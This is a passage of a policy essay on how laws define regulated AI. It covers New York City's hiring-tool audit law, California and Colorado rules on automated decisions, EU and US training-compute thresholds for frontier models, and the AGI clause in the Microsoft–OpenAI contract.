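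A broad definition can also help prevent regulation. A moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 took the same approach to defining automated decisions. The wider the definition, the more state laws it would have blocked. Congress removed the moratorium from that year's budget bill.

### The spreadsheet dispute in New York

New York City faced the problem of breadth before the federal bill existed. In August 2017, city council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that this would create security risks and let people game the systems. The council then dropped every disclosure requirement and created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee such tools (Richardson 2019, *Confronting Black Boxes*).

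The law that set up the task force covered algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". The mayor appointed the members in May 2018, and they made the definition an early priority. They were still debating it the following winter, and in April 2019 the chairs told the council that the group had not agreed on a definition.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted that the law, read literally, might cover a spreadsheet as well as a complex predictive model. An agency employee who enters data, adds them up with a formula and looks at the total might be using an automated decision system. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it would not leave out tools that deserved attention. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the law was meant for and make the recommendations impossible to carry out.

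Meredith Whittaker, a task force member who had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued that a spreadsheet should be able to count, depending on its context and purpose. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* gives the example of an Excel formula that weights the factors that decide who can get government benefits. Robodebt's averaging could also have been done in a spreadsheet. A formula that adds up an office's stationery bill can also add up a family's income, so nobody can tell from the formula alone whether it needs oversight.

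The task force never agreed on a definition. It recommended that the city develop criteria for deciding which tools to examine first, such as how complex a tool is, how easy it is to explain, whether it uses personal information and how seriously it could affect people. Such criteria are a reasonable way to set priorities, but an agency can't apply them until it knows what tools it has.

O'Shaughnessy blames the definition for the task force's failure, but the city's secrecy may have mattered as much. Two members complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) that after almost a year the city had not identified a single system to the group. Officials cited privacy and security. They also had the task force abandon its "ADS Cards", forms on which an agency would have described how a system worked. A city spokesperson later said the group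 had reviewed examples from transport, policing, education and emergency management.

The two problems probably made each other worse. With a list of fifty real tools, the members could have dismissed the trivial ones one by one, without first agreeing on a general rule. And a definition that might cover every spreadsheet made a complete list look unmanageable.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, had suggested a compromise to the task force in which agencies could exclude categories such as short-lived Excel formulas if they published each exclusion with their reasons and allowed the public to challenge it. The council later chose a simpler solution in a measure on reporting the tools that agencies use. The text that BetaNYC (2021) quotes exempts several tools from reporting, including calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets.

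### Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates private employers' use of tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or a promotion. Before using one, an employer needs an independent bias audit less than a year old and must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

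A bias audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In the city's example, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of about 0.84. The law does not require any particular ratio, but under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, so a poor result can lead to lawsuits.

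To meet the definition, a tool must derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", and the employer must use its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law excludes spreadsheets and calculators only when they neither support such decisions nor materially affect people, so ranking applicants in Excel doesn't by itself exempt an employer.

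The law did not explain how much assistance is "substantial". In 2023 the agency that enforces it, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, adopted a rule that limits the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

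Suppose an employer bases 30% of each applicant's mark on the tool's score, 30% on an interview and 40% on experience. The law does not cover the tool, although its score will decide many close cases. If the employer raises the score's share to 41% and lowers the share for experience to 29%, the law covers the tool, even though the applicants cannot see the difference.

However, an employer can't avoid the law just by having a person make the final choice, because the law also covers screening. The agency gives the example of a tool that only helps decide who gets an interview. If nobody reads the applications that score below 60, the employer has relied on the score alone at that stage.

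The agency said little about why it chose such a narrow reading. It listed the change among its revisions with the explanation "to ensure greater focus".

The same rule limits the technical part. The tool must make a prediction or classification, and a computer must, at least in part, identify the inputs and their relative importance to improve accuracy. A spreadsheet formula with weights that a personnel manager made up fails this test, even if hiring depends on its result alone. If a computer fitted the weights to past hirings, the formula probably passes, though an employer might argue that people chose the inputs. This distinction between weights set by people and weights fitted by a computer is much the same as the one that causes trouble under the EU's AI Act, even though the law seemed to be about the tool's role.

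### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the main study of how employers responded. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students from a Cornell University lecture class searched the websites of 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

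| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The others did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one but decided that it fell outside the definition, or sent their notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. The study's title refers to this uncertainty. An outsider who doesn't know how an employer uses its tools can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

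In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 over the two years from July 2023. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, reviewed procedures and records, and made test calls to the city's complaints line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency.

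The auditors also repeated the agency's check of 32 companies with published bias audits. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases, concerning matters such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the people who did them.

### Is the definition to blame, or the enforcement?

Employers' own explanations point to the definition. *Null Compliance* reports that 23 of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers said the law did not apply to them. One employer on the students' list had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. But 26 replies are few, and companies with a comfortable answer were probably more likely to reply. The replies also don't show how many of the 23 used a scoring tool at all.

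The definition can't explain every missing audit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to publish it. Those employers knew that the law applied. They may have feared that a poor result would help someone sue them for discrimination, which could cost far more than the city's fines. The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, do worse than that.

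Employers can withhold an audit at fairly low risk because enforcement is weak. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about. The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources prevented a more active approach. The lack of evidence means little because the agency had barely looked for violations.

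The Comptroller's review can't show how many employers wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them, because all 32 companies it covered had already published an audit. Finding those employers would require checking how employers weigh their tools' scores. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement, while *Null Compliance* reports that it gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. The two accounts differ because the law lets city lawyers start any proceeding needed to correct a violation but does not expressly entitle the agency to demand an employer's records to find one.

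The effects of the definition therefore can't be fully separated from those of weak enforcement. When a law's coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives a score internally, even a diligent agency would find it hard to enforce, and this agency was not diligent. The definition probably explains much of why employers that use scores alongside interviews haven't published audits, but it doesn't explain any of the faults in the 32 audits that were published.

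A better test would be to inspect a random sample of employers that say they are exempt. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody has complained about, so this evidence may not be available soon.

### California's retreat from "facilitate"

California's privacy agency started with a broad definition and narrowed it twice. Cavello and colleagues trace its draft to the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Every version requires "automated decisionmaking technology" to process personal information and use computation, but the versions differ in how much of the decision the technology must take over.

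| Version | What the technology must do | A manager treats a tool's score as a key factor, but decides after studying the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of late 2023 | Make or execute a decision, or "facilitate" a human one | Covered |
| Proposal of November 2024 | Execute a decision, or replace or "substantially facilitate" a human one | Covered |
| Final rule of September 2025 | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decisionmaking | Not covered |

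In the final rule, a technology substantially replaces human decisionmaking if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. The agency also defined human involvement, which New York's rule does not. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it does not meet these conditions, so the rule still covers the tool.

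From January 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care, must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. They must also assess the risks of using the technology.

Businesses had lobbied hard against the cost of the earlier versions. The agency's staff estimated in 2025 that its changes would reduce businesses' first-year costs from about $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. These figures do not isolate the effect of the definition, because the agency also removed behavioural advertising and some kinds of profiling from the rules on automated decisions, and shortened the list of significant decisions. They give an idea of how much companies can save when a law's scope is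 narrowed, but they don't show how many people lost a protection they would have used.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 combined the two approaches to scope. It defined an AI system in words close to the OECD's, and classed such a system as "high-risk" if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision". This was a decision that significantly affected someone's access to, for example, education, work, loans, housing, insurance or health care, or what they paid for it.

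A substantial factor had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. This test is much easier to meet than New York's. A score that counts for 30% of an applicant's mark can easily alter the outcome, even if two other criteria count for as much or more.

But the act's first condition could exclude tools that meet the second. A landlord might reject tenants by using a program that adds up points from a table the landlord wrote. The program makes a consequential decision, but under the narrower readings of "infers" it is not an AI system.

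The act also excluded calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spellcheckers, spam filters and other listed technologies from the high-risk category, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. California's final rule and New York's law contain similar lists with similar exceptions. Such lists may reassure a company that it need not audit its spellchecker, but they do not settle whether a spreadsheet that ranks tenants is covered, because that still depends on the spreadsheet's part in the decision.

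Colorado's original act never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged it. The state's attorney general then said that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). On 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the act's effective date, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the original "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

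The definition was one of several reasons for the repeal. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to growing worries about overregulation, which also prompted the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own act. The new Colorado law drops many of the procedural duties, including impact assessments.

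The replacement regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. The new law focuses on tools that process personal data and generate outputs such as predictions and recommendations, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law's duties apply when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. Companies will have to give people information and certain rights, and document their tools.

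The new law's duties are lighter and lawyers describe it as narrower, but its scope may be wider in one respect. If a tool no longer has to infer anything, the landlord's table of points could count. More will also depend on how much influence is "material", and people could argue either way about a score that merely sits in the file next to an interview report.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosure requirements by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado passed what many called the country's first comprehensive AI law but has gone two and a half years without applying one.

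### The human reviewer

The main objection to limits like New York's and California's is that a company can escape its duties by putting a person between the tool and the decision. The table shows how the texts would treat a program that learned from past hiring decisions and now scores job applicants, depending on what the recruiter does.

| Text | The program rejects low scorers by itself | A recruiter approves every recommendation unread | A recruiter weighs the score equally with an interview and experience |
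|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill, 2019 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York City, with the 2023 rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California, final rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered, if the review is genuine |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Covered | Probably covered | Depends on "materially" |

So a purely nominal reviewer does not take the program out of scope under any of these texts. In practice it may well do so, because the company holds the evidence. A recruiter who spends four seconds on each file can claim to have weighed several factors carefully, and a rejected applicant cannot show otherwise. California's three conditions help because an inspector can at least ask whether the recruiter opened the file and has ever overruled the program. New York's rule depends on the weight given to each factor, which many recruiters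 never write down.

The drafters had serious reasons to limit which tools count. Without a limit, an employer might have to pay for an annual audit of a program whose score it hardly looks at. A limit also rewards employers that let people decide, and someone who really examines the file can catch mistakes, as Australia's compliance officers did before Robodebt. *Null Compliance* concedes that New York's exemption may encourage employers to rely less on their tools, and one company told the researchers that it no longer used them for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether this reduces discrimination, because human recruiters are also biased and nobody audits them.

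Whether it makes sense to exempt tools that merely assist a human decision depends on the duty the law imposes. California's main new right is to opt out of an automated decision, which would add little for someone whose case a competent person has already decided. New York's main duty is to check a tool for bias. A score that is biased against women still harms them if it counts for 30% of the mark instead of 41%, though somewhat less, and it might even do more harm at 30% if the other criteria leave many candidates nearly tied. The argument for the exemption is therefore much weaker in New York, and also weaker for the risk assessments that California attaches to the same definition.

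*Null Compliance* proposes basing a hiring law's scope on a tool's purpose. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how it was built or how the employer uses it. Applicants would then have the same protection from the same program at every company, and an inspector would only have to look at the program's output to tell whether the law applies.

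This would bring the spreadsheet back under the law. A shop that sorts twenty applicants by exam mark produces a ranking, and with so few people, an annual independent audit would cost more than any benefit it could plausibly bring. The law could exempt small employers or require only a notice for simple tools. Either rule would be easier to check than how much a number on the screen influenced a recruiter.

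## Models defined by training compute: EU and US rules for the largest systems

A law can define a hiring tool by its purpose, which is to score applicants, but a large language model has no single purpose. One company may use it to summarise contracts and another to write software, and the developer can't foresee every use. Eleanor Tursman, in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, compares this difference to the one between a calculator and a computer.

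Lawmakers who want to place duties on the developer therefore need a criterion that applies before anyone has chosen a use for the model. The EU, California, New York and Illinois use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points.

### Why lawmakers count operations

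The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but it doesn't specify how many tasks are enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of tasks is not feasible, and use training compute instead because developers can check it easily. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data, which both affect what a model can do, into one number.

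Developers also know this number roughly in advance, since they have to reserve the hardware. On the guidelines' assumptions about one widely used chip, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million hours of chip time, or three months on 25,000 chips. Few companies can afford that. Cavello and colleagues describe the EU's thresholds as a way to reach specific large companies, much as the EU's Digital Services Act identifies the biggest online platforms by whether they have 45 million monthly users.

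A compute threshold also avoids most disputes about what counts as AI. California's SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), borrows the OECD's language about inferring outputs from inputs. That language is hard to apply to credit scorecards, but lawyers are unlikely to argue that a model trained with 10^26 operations does not infer.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

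| Training compute | Law | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | EU, Commission guidelines | The model is probably a general-purpose AI model. The developer must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and hacking. |
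| More than 10^26 operations | US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | The developer had to report to the federal government. |
| More than 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | The developer must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. |
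| More than 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two tiers apply, but the deadline for incidents is 72 hours. Developers above the revenue limit must also register and help pay for the regulator. |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

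New York's law closely matches California's because New York rewrote its original act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed that act in December 2025, while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed the amendments in March 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law with the same threshold.

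Because of the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few customers could train a model above 10^26 operations and have only the basic duties. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the penalties for failing to publish documents or report incidents (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) apply only to developers above the revenue limit.

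### Two models worked through

The EU guidelines give a formula for estimating the compute behind many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model processes during training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

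| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| General-purpose model in the EU? | Yes, very probably | Yes, very probably |
| Presumed systemic risk in the EU? | No | Yes |
| Frontier model in California or New York? | No | No |

The larger model would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. So its developer might have to test it for systemic risks under EU law while having no obligations under either state's frontier law.

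In the EU, the difference between the two models matters most if their developers release them as open source. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The smaller model's developer would then have to provide little more than the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The licence must be truly open to qualify, and a clause that requires companies with many users to get a special licence is enough to lose the exemption.

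The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that calculates 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25. For the systemic-risk threshold, developers also have to count the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on extra data) and for generating private training data. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

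### Generality as an idea of intelligence

The AI Act's reference to a wide range of tasks is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. Under both, excelling at one task is not enough. If a company used 10^24 FLOP to train a model only to play chess, the model would not be general-purpose under the guidelines, because it cannot generate language, images or video. A model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech would pass the compute and output tests, since it generates text, but the guidelines exclude it too because it does only one job.

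Compute is therefore only evidence of generality, and the statutory definition prevails if the two conflict. The Commission emphasizes language because it thinks language makes a model general. It argues that models use language to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

The compute threshold corresponds only roughly to model size. Recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters and a lot of training data as general, so the Commission looked at how much compute it takes to train models of about that size. One of its eight examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training used only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another is above the threshold with 600 million parameters, because its developer used far more data.

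According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller example models, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI, a research group, had identified at least 201 models that met the higher figure and another 126 that might.

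At 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act's test changes from the breadth of a model's capabilities to how they rank against those of other models. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Like an IQ score, this standard is relative to the comparison group, and the Commission confirms that it is not a fixed level. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is no longer among the best. The developer of the larger model in the table might well succeed today, since other models have used several times as much compute.

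This is a questionable way to define a danger. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent can still do so after a competitor releases a better model. Society may have adapted to the older model by then, and criminals may prefer the newer one, but neither is certain. The Commission does reject the excuse that a developer's safeguards make its model harmless. Safeguards can reduce the risk, but they don't take the model out of the category.

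### How well compute tracks capability

The main recent critique is *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. It argues that the thresholds have no strong technical basis. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had used that much training compute. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

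The Center for Data Innovation concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover hundreds. But these figures don't measure how dangerous the models are. If all 200 could help someone kill fifty people, a law against catastrophic risk would have good reason to cover them all. Raising the threshold as the technology advances makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading companies, but if the aim is to guard against a fixed danger, the threshold should stay the same or even fall.

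A compute threshold might have to fall because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose better methods cut the training compute needed for some dangerous skill by two thirds every year. A skill that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so a model could have it and still be far below the American threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, has a similar effect. Suppose a company uses the 405-billion-parameter model above to write a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 8.1 × 10^23 operations. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including this text, which takes another 7.2 × 10^23. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24, well below 10^25. The EU guidelines do not count the compute that trained the larger model, although the smaller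 one may have inherited many of its abilities.

The guidelines are less clear if the same company developed both the large model and the small one distilled from it. They treat anything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. A regulator could argue that the small model is a later version of the large one.

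Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the first version of the act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Other models had to cost more than $100 million and use 10^26 operations to be covered. The amendments removed both rules.

Critics of the cost floor may have overlooked the advantage of a compute threshold that would rise without a new law. The New York State Senate's original text based cost on the market price of cloud computing when training began, so as prices fell, developers could have used more compute before reaching $100 million. However, the compute threshold would have risen whether or not models at the old level had become any safer.

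Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after training. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so much of their computation happens each time someone asks a question. If a company let a model work ten times longer on every question, the model could perhaps solve much harder problems, but its training compute would stay the same.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". These objections don't establish how often it fails. Compute is probably still a good guide when the difference is very large, such as between two models from the same year trained with 10^23 and 10^26 operations. It is much less reliable for comparing models just above and below a threshold, or models developed several years apart.

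### Where a model ends and a system begins

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them. A company that puts its own model into its own chatbot may have to follow both. If another company builds a hiring program on the model, the model's developer must follow the rules for models, and the company that built the program must follow the rules for high-risk systems. The developer must also give that company enough information to comply.

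But lawmakers rarely define "AI model" clearly. In their review, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. California's legislators took the OECD's definition of an AI system, made few changes, and called the result an "artificial intelligence model", so a model there is a kind of system.

Sun and colleagues propose a clearer distinction between model and system for neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations that use the parameters. The system is the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

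Suppose a developer removes a separate filter that blocks a chatbot's users from asking about poisons. Under this proposal, that changes the system but not the model. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, so the developer could argue that it owes no report, even though the chatbot has become more dangerous. If the developer had instead trained the model to refuse such questions, reversing that training would have changed the parameters and therefore the model.

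Courts and regulators already have to decide which part of an AI system is at fault. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chat app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the app's developers rather than the developer of the underlying model because other parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and allowed it back after OpenAI made additional disclosures. OpenAI changed the service, but the personal data may have remained embedded in the model.

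### Who has the duties after fine-tuning

A hospital might take a general model and train it further on medical records. Under the EU guidelines, the hospital becomes the provider of a new model only if this training significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change.

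For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. Training on a billion tokens would take the hospital about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the original. The European Commission admits that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and expects the number to grow.

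This spares the hospital a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. Training a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons may take very little compute. It could still change systemic risk enough to make the person who did it a provider under the Commission's general test, even though the compute indicator suggests otherwise.

The fallback rule is also strange. If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A third of the 405-billion-parameter model's actual training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify that model would therefore become a provider if the original developer had kept its compute figures secret, but not if it had published them.

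A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

California and New York have no one-third rule. They define a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a company that adds a little training to somebody else's model has not itself used 10^26 operations, so it probably has no duties under either state's law.

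### Capability, company size or designation

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed threshold with one based on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would write the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. In principle this fits the purpose of the laws much better, because it would cover a small distilled model that could design a virus and exempt a huge model that could not.

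Timing is a difficulty because a developer can calculate compute before training starts but can test capabilities only once there is something to test. The developer may need good security before then, since thieves can steal a model before anyone evaluates it. Tests also need constant revision, and a company that helps to write them has an interest in the result. An explicit instruction from Congress would at least give the federal body firm legal authority to update the definition, which matters more since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling.

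California's law is a partial compromise. Compute and revenue determine which developers must write a safety plan, and the plan must explain how the developer will recognise capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. If a model turns out to be harmless, its developer has done some unnecessary testing and paperwork, which is a tolerable error. But the compromise does not address dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

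Some laws could instead rely on the developer's size. Revenue is easy to verify and can be used to identify who can afford an audit, but regulators learn little about the model from it. The EU can also designate particular models. The Commission can declare that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This could catch a distilled model or one that reasons for a long time. However, the developer's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the model may have been public for months by then. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

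A compute threshold and designation work better together than either alone, because the threshold lets most developers tell early whether they are covered, and the regulator can correct the result. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered and whether developers could tell before training that they would be. But it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

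### The bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress in late 2026 would give the definition more serious consequences. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced AI and could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | How its backers or reporters describe what it covers | What follows |
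|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The "largest developers and most advanced models", with duties that vary by the developer's size | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The bill's emphasis on the developer's size is similar to California's revenue test. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

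The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not specify how advanced a model must be to count as "frontier". "Frontier" and "advanced" are relative terms, as is the EU's "most advanced models", so a developer can't tell from these terms alone whether its next model will need an audit.

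The MONITOR Act needs the most precise definition of the three. Under SB 53, a developer that wrongly thinks it is covered publishes a report unnecessarily. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the same mistake could keep a harmless model off the market for months, and a developer that wrongly thinks it is not covered could sell a dangerous model without approval. With a compute threshold, developers would know early on that they had to apply, and the regulator could then use its own tests to decide which models to hold back.

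## AGI and superintelligence as legal terms

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, but a few contracts and bills attach consequences directly to a level of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work, and superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people. Neither term had an agreed test when lawyers started using it.

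### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft has been a partner of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019. Some of its rights to OpenAI's technology were to last only until OpenAI achieved AGI. According to a report quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's history of the clause, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the total to which investors including Microsoft were entitled.

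This is a poor definition of intelligence. If five companies built equally intelligent machines, competition could push prices so low that none of them made $100 billion, while a less intelligent product with no rivals might. But the test suited the contract because it protected the investors' return before Microsoft lost its rights. It was also less precise than it looks, since deciding whether a system is "capable of generating" that much requires a forecast as well as accounts.

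According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and regain control of its technology, and gave Microsoft a reason to make that harder. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone. The announcement did not specify what standard the panel would apply or who would choose its members.

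In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling other firms access to OpenAI's models | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

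Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would therefore have lost two years of access to the research, as well as its share of the revenue.

The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes to mean that the "until AGI" clause is gone. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* presents the new agreement as simpler and more predictable. The change doesn't prove that AGI is impossible to define, since the companies may have had other commercial reasons for it. Still, both companies knew far more about AI than most courts do and had billions of dollars at stake, and they ended up preferring a date to an AGI clause.

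### Superintelligence as a subject of study

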